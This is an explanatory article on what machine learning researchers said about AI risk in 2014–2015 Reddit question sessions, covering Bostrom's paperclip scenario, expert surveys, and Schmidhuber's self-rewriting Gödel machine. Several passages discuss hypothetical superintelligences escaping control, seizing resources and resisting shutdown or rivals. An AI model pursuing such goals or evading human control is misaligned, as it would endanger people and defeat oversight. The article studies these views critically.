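# What machine learning researchers said about AI risk in their Reddit question sessions, 2014 to 2015

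## The sessions and the debate around them

In 2014 and 2015 six prominent machine learning researchers answered questions from the public on Reddit, a website made up of user-run discussion forums. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber each held a session, and Andrew Ng and Adam Coates held one together. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, and all six worked on deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Most questions were about deep learning and how to get into the field. A few were about whether machines might surpass human intelligence, and whether people would survive if they did.

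Those few answers matter mainly because of an argument outside the forum. By early 2015 journalists were telling the public that real AI researchers did not share the fears of Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, and they were quoting several of the six to support this.

### Five sessions on one forum

An AMA ("Ask Me Anything") is a Reddit session in which a guest answers written questions from anyone who joins. The guest chooses which questions to answer and may answer only part of one. When Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates held an AMA for Reddit's general readership in January 2015, a user called beastcoin asked how great an existential threat machine superintelligence posed and whether encrypting all internet traffic would help. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quoted his reply, in which he placed himself "in the camp that is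 concerned" but did not address encryption.

The forum r/MachineLearning drew a narrower crowd of researchers and students who had read the papers. According to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, the most popular question to Schmidhuber was why his group did not post the code behind its competition wins. The reader who asked it complained that without the code, the results were "almost always not helpful for pushing the research forward". One of Hinton's readers wanted a response to Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who had told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody knows how neurons learn. Some of the questions on risk were just as pointed. One reader quoted Schmidhuber's earlier statement that all attempts to guarantee friendly AIs "seem doomed" and asked whether he still believed it. That question was harder to answer with a pleasantry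 than beastcoin's. But another reader just asked Schmidhuber for his view of the threat from superintelligence, as anyone on Reddit might have done.

Bengio, who headed a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, held the first session early in 2014. The day is unconfirmed because the one usable report of the session, in Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016), doesn't give a date. LeCun followed on 15 May 2014. Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), a blog post published the next day, introduced him as the new director of Facebook AI Research and a professor at New York University. Hinton's session was in November 2014. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* reported that he then held a chair at the University of Toronto and worked part-time as a research scientist at Google.

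Schmidhuber, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Lugano in Switzerland, started answering questions on 4 March 2015 and was still replying on 6 March and later. Ng and Coates answered on 14 April 2015. Ng was then a Stanford professor, co-founder of the online course provider Coursera, and chief scientist at Baidu Research, the research arm of the Chinese search company. Coates directed Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) lists both Baidu positions.

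Four of the six researchers were paid at least partly by a company that was investing heavily in AI. Bengio said he stayed at a university partly because he could talk openly about his work, though he added that colleagues in large industrial laboratories had some of that freedom too. A researcher's employer is useful context for what they wrote in these sessions, but it is a poor reason on its own to discount it.

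Questions about risk were a small part of the sessions. FastML reprinted roughly two dozen of the questions that Schmidhuber answered, and two of them concerned danger from AI. The rest covered recurrent neural networks (his speciality), software libraries, doctoral programmes and the best place to publish. Schmidhuber said more about superintelligence than any other guest, so the share of risk questions in the other sessions was probably no higher.

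### Superintelligence in the news

The worry behind the risk questions goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities would therefore also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid growth in ability once AI systems can improve AI systems. Scott Alexander reprinted Good's passage in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, for readers who thought recent enthusiasts had invented the idea.

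Later writers distinguished two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* includes novel writing and persuasion among these fields. Someone can expect AGI and still doubt that superintelligence would follow quickly, or at all.

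Two more terms come from the people who worried most about AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humans. One of LeCun's questioners mentioned Yudkowsky's project by name and asked whether it was premature.

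The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for alarm in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in the summer of 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the argument. If people build machines that match them at most intellectual work, the step from there to machines much more intelligent than humans may be very short, and could produce an extremely powerful agent whose objectives do not fit human interests. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a factory AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. GiveWell stressed that the machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, without malice or misunderstanding, and takes resources that humans need because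 nothing in that goal prevents it. Newspaper versions of the argument tended to leave this out.

GiveWell, which on balance favoured preparing for the risk, listed some reasons for scepticism. Nobody knows when machines will match humans. The first very capable systems might be tools that do things like analyse scientific papers, with no goals they act on in the world. Progress past human level might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating all of them. These doubts lead to very different conclusions. A researcher who says only that AGI is far away has given a reason to wait, but has not addressed whether it would be safe.

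The public heard more about the famous people who found the argument convincing than about the argument itself. Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that in building it "we are summoning the demon". Scripps News' *Now Bill Gates Is 'Concerned' About Artificial Intelligence* presented that remark alongside Gates's Reddit answer.

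In between, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and then issued a much calmer document, an open letter on AI research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. By the time the letter appeared in *AI Magazine*, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

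The letter they had signed was mild. It called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and a person could agree with that while thinking Bostrom's scenario absurd. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories meant to endorse work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many research topics in an attached list.

Most of this debate came too late to have prompted the earliest questions. Bengio and LeCun answered before Bostrom's book was out, which may be why LeCun's questioner named Yudkowsky, who was known mostly online. Hinton's session fell between the book and the letter. Only Schmidhuber, Ng and Coates took questions after the January headlines.

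### The appeal to "genuine A.I. researchers"

Popular Science published a reply to Gates's answer of 28 January 2015 within days. *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) granted that Gates, Hawking and Musk were very clever, but asked why anyone should listen to them on this subject. The writer questioned four people chosen for their experience in machine learning and deep learning: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who had founded the AI start-up Vicarious. The writer reasoned that they would know, if anyone did, whether it was time to panic. The article concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers, people who grapple with making systems that work at all", did not expect superintelligence to creep up on them.

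This argument has some merit. People who build such systems know better than a physicist or a software magnate what the systems fail at, which in early 2015 was a great deal. It is less clear that this experience qualifies anyone to predict what machines will do in forty years, or whether a far more capable machine would stay under control. The article did not distinguish between knowing the limits of current systems and being able to make these predictions.

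It also made the two camps look further apart than they were. According to CSER's list, both founders of Vicarious, George and Phoenix, had signed the open letter that same month. They evidently saw no conflict between asking for research on safe AI and telling a journalist that superintelligence did not concern them at present.

Other outlets drew the same contrast. Popular Science ran a print version in its March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), in which Bengio worried that talk of extreme danger might turn away students and investors, and might even lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. On 5 March, while Schmidhuber was still answering questions on Reddit, *Fortune* published *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), which contrasted scientists with "big names in technology". The website Fusion presented Ng as the man "actually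 building AI".

Alexander wrote that around 2007 people dismissed the risk on the grounds that only internet cranks believed in it, and that once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, the objection became that no real expert in the field agreed with them. In his Slate Star Codex post, he answered with a list of established AI researchers who took the risk seriously, including a passage Schmidhuber had written in his AMA only weeks earlier. He also cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers on average gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, though he conceded that those who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

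### What survives of the answers

Usable reports of answers about risk exist for two of the five sessions, Schmidhuber's and LeCun's. FastML printed two of Schmidhuber's exchanges about risk, and Slate Star Codex printed a third. LeCun's answers survive because readers who followed the debate copied them out within days. KDnuggets published two reports on Hinton's session, which include some forecasts about what neural networks would soon do but nothing on danger. The reports of the Bengio session and of the Ng and Coates session contain no answers about risk.

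That silence is weak evidence about what happened in the sessions, because the people who summarized them wrote for practitioners and picked what their readers could use. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* is a long digest with sections on kernel methods, physics and the programming framework Torch, but it omits everything LeCun wrote about existential risk. Another blogger's selection, *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014), was aimed at students and opened with advice on which courses to take. Someone who read only these two pages would conclude that the subject never came up. Analytics Vidhya's 2016 digest of Schmidhuber's answers also left out his remarks on existential risk and included those on recurrent networks, composing music and medical diagnosis.

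The quoted wording also needs some care. In Analytics Vidhya's digest, LeCun's advice on a career in deep learning includes a line about learning what to ignore and how to approximate. In FastML's fuller version, that line belongs to an answer about why physics is good training. The digest's editors joined separate answers into one quotation without marking the join. This does little harm there, but in an answer about human extinction, a dropped qualification could change the meaning. Analytics Vidhya's report on Ng and Coates presents their answers as joint and only occasionally indicates which of them was writing.

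The reports of the sessions with Bengio, Hinton, Ng and Coates do not show whether nobody asked about AI risk, the guest skipped the question, or an editor cut the reply.

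## LeCun, Bengio, Hinton, Ng and Coates: general AI as a distant prospect

LeCun answered two questions about the dangers of AI in May 2014. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky's Friendly AI effort was premature or fully worth the time. LeCun replied that researchers were "still very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk, so there was time to think about how to deal with it. But he also said that people had to take the problem "very seriously", as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

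The other reader asked LeCun about his biggest hopes and fears. He expected AI to drive cars, help doctors make decisions and mediate people's dealings with the digital world and with each other. He said societies would need rules against misuse, for example to protect privacy. He expected AI to arrive gradually rather than "happen one day out of the blue", and to be no more and no less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car, air travel, television, the computer or the internet.

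### Do LeCun's two answers fit together?

At first sight, the answers seem inconsistent. If a sufficiently intelligent machine could end humanity, as the first answer allows, its arrival is hardly comparable to that of plumbing or television, which nobody has had to treat as a threat to human survival.

Perhaps LeCun had two different periods in mind. His second answer gives examples of what specialised systems might do within a decade or two, while his first is about far more advanced machines. But he put no date on "the arrival of AI", and a reader could easily take the plumbing comparison to apply to both periods.

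LeCun may also have thought that the danger was real but that people could manage it if AI arrived gradually, much as they learned to manage cars. That view depends heavily on the arrival being "progressive", and the reported answers give no argument that it would be. He told one reader that the machines were far off and the other that they would arrive gradually, and he told both that there was time. Distance and gradualness are separate claims, because a machine eighty years away could still go from harmless to uncontrollable within a month, and one ten years away could improve slowly enough for regulators to keep up.

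Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex a year later, thought the serious disagreement among researchers was about this. Some believed it was safe to deal with the problem when it came. Others feared a "hard takeoff", a rise in ability so fast that only preparing beforehand would help.

LeCun's nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds. Alexander reprinted Stuart Russell's remark that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy. Building a bomb took another twelve years, so the example is better evidence that an expert's confident prediction can quickly prove wrong than that there would be little time to prepare.

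LeCun did not clearly answer the first reader's question about whether Friendly AI work was premature. His statement that "we have time to think" could mean that people should start thinking now or that they could safely wait. By May 2015 he favored starting now, and called for AI ethics panels like the bioethics panels that existed before genetic engineering was widely used.

### Error rates as a test of big claims

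LeCun was blunter about people who said they had already solved general intelligence. Both FastML and *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* reproduce his advice not to be fooled by anyone who claims to have a solution to AGI or a system that works "just like the human brain". Ask them, he wrote, what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits and ImageNet a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and researchers compared programs by the share of images they got wrong. (He made an exception for Hinton, should Hinton claim to know how the brain works.)

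In the answers that FastML collected, LeCun called Vicarious "mostly hype" and said its only demonstration was far behind what convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for images, could do. Less than a year later, Popular Science quoted him alongside the founders of Vicarious as experts.

A poor score on the test exposes an empty claim, but a good score is almost no evidence of how close AGI is, because a program could label photographs perfectly and be unable to do anything else. LeCun's list of unsolved problems better explains why he thought AGI was far away. He named two "big challenges for the next several years": combining deep learning with reasoning, and getting unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, to work. He expected dialogue systems, self-driving cars and maintenance robots in the coming decade. These are ambitious goals, but none of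 them requires a machine that can do most intellectual work.

### Hinton's forecasts

According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, Hinton expected the most exciting work of the next five years to be in "really understanding videos and text". He said he would be disappointed if, after five years, nothing could watch a YouTube video and "tell a story about what happened", but he did not give a probability. It is unconfirmed whether any system could do this by November 2019, when the five years ended. It would be hard to judge anyway, because Hinton did not indicate how much understanding the story had to show. Captioning a ten-second clip of someone chopping onions tells a story of a sort, but following a family argument and explaining who was lying would be far harder.

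Hinton said a recent result had made him believe for the first time that deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future". DeepMind had built the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to, and the network had learned a procedure for sorting. Six months earlier, LeCun had listed reasoning among the big open challenges.

A reader reminded Hinton that he had recently said in a video that computers were "still a very long way" from a model that understands what a sentence means. Hinton replied that recurrent networks now offered a lot more hope than when he made that comment, in an answer reprinted in the blog post *hintons ama is must read* (2015). He described how these networks translate English into French. One network, the encoder, reads an English sentence word by word, and its final internal state represents the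 "thought" that the sentence expresses. A second network, the decoder, starts from that state and gives a probability for each French word that might come first. The system picks a word, feeds it back in to get probabilities for the next one, and repeats this until it picks a full stop. Training adjusts both networks together to make correct translations more probable.

Hinton said this method beat the previous best system trained on the same data, and that building it had taken less than one person-year at Google, not counting the company's enormous infrastructure. He was "pretty confident" that such pairs of networks would take over machine translation within a few years.

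In this case, a leading researcher's estimate of a "very long way" had shrunk noticeably in a short time, which is a reason to be careful with LeCun's "very, very far" too. That reason is limited, because translating sentences is a much smaller problem than AGI. In the same session, Hinton said researchers were "probably a long way" from understanding how the brain learns.

He also said that the long-term future was "quite likely" to be something that most researchers then regarded as "utterly ridiculous" and would reject as a paper for NIPS, the field's main conference. He seems to have meant research methods rather than superintelligence, since he mentioned a rejected conference paper, and KDnuggets added "of machine learning" in brackets after "future". If he was right, nobody could use the methods of 2014 to predict whether AGI was near or far.

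### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In Analytics Vidhya's account of their session, Ng and Coates came closest to a forecast when they discussed methods. They said that computing power and data drove much of the progress in deep learning, that the leading edge was moving to supercomputers, and that hand-built knowledge was becoming less important. They predicted that speech recognition and language processing would increasingly follow the same path as computer vision. The account does not report how far they thought this trend could go.

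Ng made his best-known comment on the subject in an interview with Fusion in February 2015, two months before the session. The interview survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. In it, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, and people there might be dying, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

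OphilaDros quoted more of the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers took AI risk seriously. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but said this was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had.

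The argument assumes that the danger is distant and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. LeCun accepted the first premise and still told his questioner to take the problem very seriously. Ng's conclusion depends on the second, and there is a reasonable case for it. Engineers who don't know how an advanced system will work may design safeguards that don't fit it, and meanwhile they have less time for problems such as unemployment.

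Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how dismissive Ng had been. One thought that "I don't know how to productively work on that" was a fair description of the field, even for someone who had looked into it. Another said that working on Martian overpopulation today would be absurd, so the comparison made the worry look ridiculous. A third objected to the phrase "turning evil", since the danger was that a machine's programming would depart from its programmers' values. Bostrom's paperclip factory never turns evil, so that part of Ng's answer does not address Bostrom's example.

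Another weakness of the comparison is that overpopulation on Mars cannot take anyone by surprise, because a landing, a settlement and generations of births would have to come first. AI researchers have no such list of stages. Ng came close to conceding this when he repeated the comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, on the question-and-answer site Quora. He wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a technological breakthrough but that "none of us can predict when there will be one", which is hard to reconcile with confidence that the danger is centuries away. He was also more dismissive there than in the interview, seeing no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" and complaining that leaders were already misallocating resources to fight "a phantom".

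David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago whom Alexander quoted, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had told him that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. Since nobody could narrow that range, McAllester thought it prudent to consider friendly AI already. But he also expected the first AGI systems to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed for keeping later ones friendly. This gives Ng some support, because much of the useful work may have to wait until there are systems to test.

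Researchers who agree that human-level AI is far off can still disagree about whether its risks are worth studying now, and a newspaper that reports only that it is far off leaves out this disagreement. A reader called Vika made the distinction in January 2016, in a comment on V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. According to Vika, Ng thought human-level AI was ridiculously far away and forecasts beyond five years were useless, while LeCun and Bengio thought it was far from imminent but approved of people thinking about long-term safety. Bengio had just said in an interview that "we ought to be talking about these things", though misuse of AI worried him more than computers taking over the world.

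### Even odds by 2040

None of the five gave a date for AGI in any reported session answer. The usual comparison from the time is the survey Alexander cited, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about 550 people when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming science continued without major disruption. They also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

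| Group | Replies | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after (median) | Chance of "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
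| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The well-known 2040 estimate is the median of all the replies, and people who attended the conferences on general intelligence lowered it considerably. They made up over two-fifths of the replies and were the only group with a median before 2048. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that such people might be predisposed to expect early success, and that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI. The averages also leave out everyone who answered "never": seven people for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question.

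Alexander's doubt about who had replied had some basis. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of the three were from highly cited authors, who both gave earlier dates than their group's median, but three answers are too few to show whether the original respondents were representative.

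Walsh asked other experts the same question in early 2017. The median year for even odds was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Readers of the news site The Conversation, most of them presumably not experts, gave 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave even odds of a machine able to do almost every human task by 2060. The dates from these better samples of experts are therefore about twenty years later than 2040, but only about ten years later than the 2050 that the most cited authors gave.

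This fits LeCun's "very, very far" fairly well, since someone speaking in 2014 might well describe 2050 or 2060 that way. It fits Ng's "hundreds of years" badly, although Ng was estimating when AI might turn evil, which could come long after human-level ability. Such estimates depend a great deal on how the question is worded and who is asked. Müller and Bostrom reprint results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 100 of 123 participants thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

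In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to test Bostrom's evidence by asking 193 Fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Hinton was among the 80, according to Walsh, so he evidently did not expect superintelligence before 2026. The poll cannot distinguish LeCun's position from Ng's, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2050 and the year 3000. Walsh found its answers roughly compatible with those in Müller and Bostrom's survey, as far as such different questions can be compared.

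Etzioni thought his poll refuted Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential. According to Alexander, Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the researchers he surveyed did. The most cited authors in that survey, whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, still gave an average chance of 8% that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

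## Schmidhuber: superintelligence is coming and cannot be controlled

Schmidhuber wrote on Reddit that even minor extensions of existing algorithms would "achieve many important superhuman feats", and guessed that the field's explosion was already in its "ignition phase". Slate Star Codex also quotes his contribution to the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, where he expected an intelligence explosion "within the next few decades" if trends continued.

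When a reader asked about the threat to mankind, Schmidhuber guessed, in the answer that FastML printed, that there was "no lasting way of controlling" systems that are much smarter than humans and pursue their own goals. He hoped that people would be safe anyway. He argued that creatures are mostly interested in those they can compete or collaborate with, as politicians are in other politicians and goats in other goats. Superintelligent machines would therefore mostly care about one another, and would pay humans about as much attention as humans pay ants. He added that people are much smarter than ants but have not wiped them out, apart from "the few that invade our homes", and that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the people.

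He also thought the machines would want to live away from Earth. Humans need the thin layer of life around the planet, but its oxygen makes many robots rust. The rest of the solar system suits properly designed machines and has far more to offer them, as the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Schmidhuber imagined robot factories in the asteroid belt copying themselves from the material there, and robot minds travelling by radio from senders to receivers. He thought such a civilisation would have little reason to care about "our puny territory". He told another reader that the biggest threat to humans would "as always come from other humans", because people have similar goals, which bring them into conflict.

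He hedged nearly all of this with "I guess" and "we may hope", and introduced the asteroid belt with "Let's go crazy". Still, he gave up on controlling the machines and relied entirely on their lack of interest in people to keep people safe.

### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber also answered a question about AI risk. He called Stuart Russell's concerns "reasonable" and asked whether anyone could shape the impact of AI. He wrote that, at first glance, his own Gödel machine seemed to offer a way to do so.

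Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its programmers start by giving it a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. A typical one is

$$U_t = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\,]$$

Here *t* is the present step, *T* is the last step of the machine's life, and each *r* is the reward it receives at one step. *E* is the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment, and what is known about how that environment behaves. The machine tries to maximise the total reward it can expect from now on.

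The initial program has two parts. One acts in the world using any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the initial program itself. It tests pairs of candidate programs and proofs until it finds a proof that switching to the candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and the machine then switches. The new program may replace all of the old code. Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007), on the history and future of AI, allows even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

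If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find something better later. The proof must therefore show that switching now beats waiting for whatever the current searcher would find. A rewrite that doubles a robot's speed would fail this test if it ruled out a tenfold gain that the searcher was going to reach. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that each self-change is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources.

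The Gödel machine is attractive for safety because it evaluates every change to itself by its original utility function. If that function rewarded human welfare, the machine would not adopt a rewrite that made it stop pursuing welfare, unless it could prove that the rewrite would improve welfare. So the programmers have a chance, at the beginning, to set it on what Schmidhuber called the "right" path. But the proof does not show that they wrote the right function. A Gödel machine given the goal of Bostrom's paperclip factory would keep to that goal just as reliably.

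The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. These limits did not worry Schmidhuber, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers regularly adopt changes because of good test results, without proof that the changes are useful.

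Schlak (2026) reported in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the proofs a Gödel machine needs are hard to construct in practice. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was not feasible until powerful agents based on language models appeared, and some of these systems replaced proof with testing. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts from one coding agent that modifies its own code. It tests the resulting agents on programming benchmarks, stores them in an archive and picks the parents of the next generation from there. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lists Schmidhuber as a co-author of a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this successor guides the process by the productivity of a whole clade, which in biology is an ancestor and all its descendants.

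These systems lack the feature that made Schmidhuber's design interesting for safety, because a better benchmark score shows only that an agent writes better code, not that it still serves its original goal.

### Rivals with other goals

Schmidhuber himself raised the main objection to the "right path", which is that other people could give their own Gödel machines different utility functions, and the machines would compete. Goals "more compatible with our physical universe" would find a niche, whether or not they were good for humans.

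He had been blunter in 2011, when a LessWrong contributor emailed AI experts about the dangers. According to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he put the probability that badly done AI would wipe out humanity at "Low for the next few months". Asked how likely a human-level AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, he replied "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there". He then quoted the same passage about doomed attempts at friendly AI that a Reddit reader put to him four years later. It continues with predictions that physics and the supply of resources will decide which machines multiply, and that the "survivors will define" which values are good "in hindsight".

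One reader of the emailed answers thought Schmidhuber contradicted himself by seeming to expect both an extremely fast takeoff and many competing machines. The reader argued that a machine that became superintelligent within days might take over before it had any rivals, and its initial utility function would then matter enormously. Another reader replied that the world is a big place and that a machine without physical means could get stuck on practical problems. If AI arrives gradually, as LeCun expected, rivals are much more likely and giving the first machine a good utility function matters less.

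Another LessWrong reader was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that whoever finds a recipe for such machines shouldn't publish it. When the Reddit reader suggested the same, Schmidhuber asked whether it would be better if "some single guy" had the recipe. This is a fair reply, because preventing the competition through secrecy would mean trusting one person to choose the goal.

But the reader had also asked whether Schmidhuber still thought the attempts at friendly AI were doomed, and he just pointed to his "optimistic answer" about ants and asteroids. That answer, in which conflicts are rare because machines have better things to do elsewhere, is hard to reconcile with the older passage, in which users build machines whose goals often conflict with those of humans. Schmidhuber did not explain why a machine built to run a company or win a war would lose interest in the Earth.

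### Ants and anthills

Hawking used ants to reach the opposite conclusion to Schmidhuber's when he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015 (Tegmark 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He told a teacher of AI that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who is probably "not an evil ant-hater", but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

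Schmidhuber and Hawking both assumed that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. Schmidhuber observed that the world's ants as a whole are thriving, while Hawking considered a single anthill in the way of a dam. Ants as a group survive people's indifference because they are tiny, numerous and spread over large areas that nobody is flooding. But humans depend on farmland, water and power supplies, which an industrial machine economy might also need. Schmidhuber made an exception for ants that get into houses, so he had already accepted that people kill ants when the two compete for space.

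Schmidhuber conceded more in a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. Asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no and pointed out that there are still lots of frogs. But he admitted that humans were responsible for "the accidental extermination of a lot of species", which is what Hawking was warning about.

Schmidhuber's claim that conflict comes from shared goals has the same weakness, because the dam builder and the ants have no goal in common but still need the same valley. Hawking thought such conflicts would happen often. Citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he argued that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gain resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it achieve that goal. A biologist had objected that living things compete for resources only because evolution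 selected them for reproduction. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, but thought the drive for resources would develop anyway.

Schmidhuber's prediction of competing machines strengthens Hawking's case. If machines multiply and the most successful goals spread, that is a form of selection, and a machine that ignores useful resources on Earth could lose out to one that takes them.

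His best argument is that space is abundant. A civilisation with access to the rest of the sun's light would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth's share, so even a slight preference for leaving people alone might be enough to save them. But this argument only applies once the machines have left Earth. In an interview with the Chinese technology site Jazzyear (田, 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*), he said that machines would first have to mine and refine raw materials, build the machines that build other machines, and repair their own factories. He expected "enormous commercial pressure" to create such a society because its owners would become very rich. Its early growth would presumably happen on Earth, using the same mines and power stations that people use.

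Not all the machines would have to leave. Schmidhuber predicted in the same interview that "almost all AIs" would soon be far from Earth, and that the solar system's economy would become billions of times larger than it is now. If only a billionth of that economy stayed behind, it would be at least as large as today's entire human economy. The machines could also deprive Earth of sunlight. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber noted that most of the sun's energy now escapes unused and predicted, "It's not going to stay like that." If machines collected nearly all of it, they would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and indifferent machines would have no reason to do so.

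Unlike ants, which did not design humans and cannot build a competitor to them, people will choose the first goals of their machines and so have an influence over them. People might also try to switch a machine off or build a rival, so a superintelligence could have good reason not to ignore them.

### Ten thousand times faster by 2035

A reader asked Schmidhuber where machine learning would be in five, ten and twenty years. He predicted that by 2035 computers would be more than 10,000 times faster at the same price if Moore's law held, meaning that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. He said this sounded "more or less" like the power of a human brain in a small portable device.

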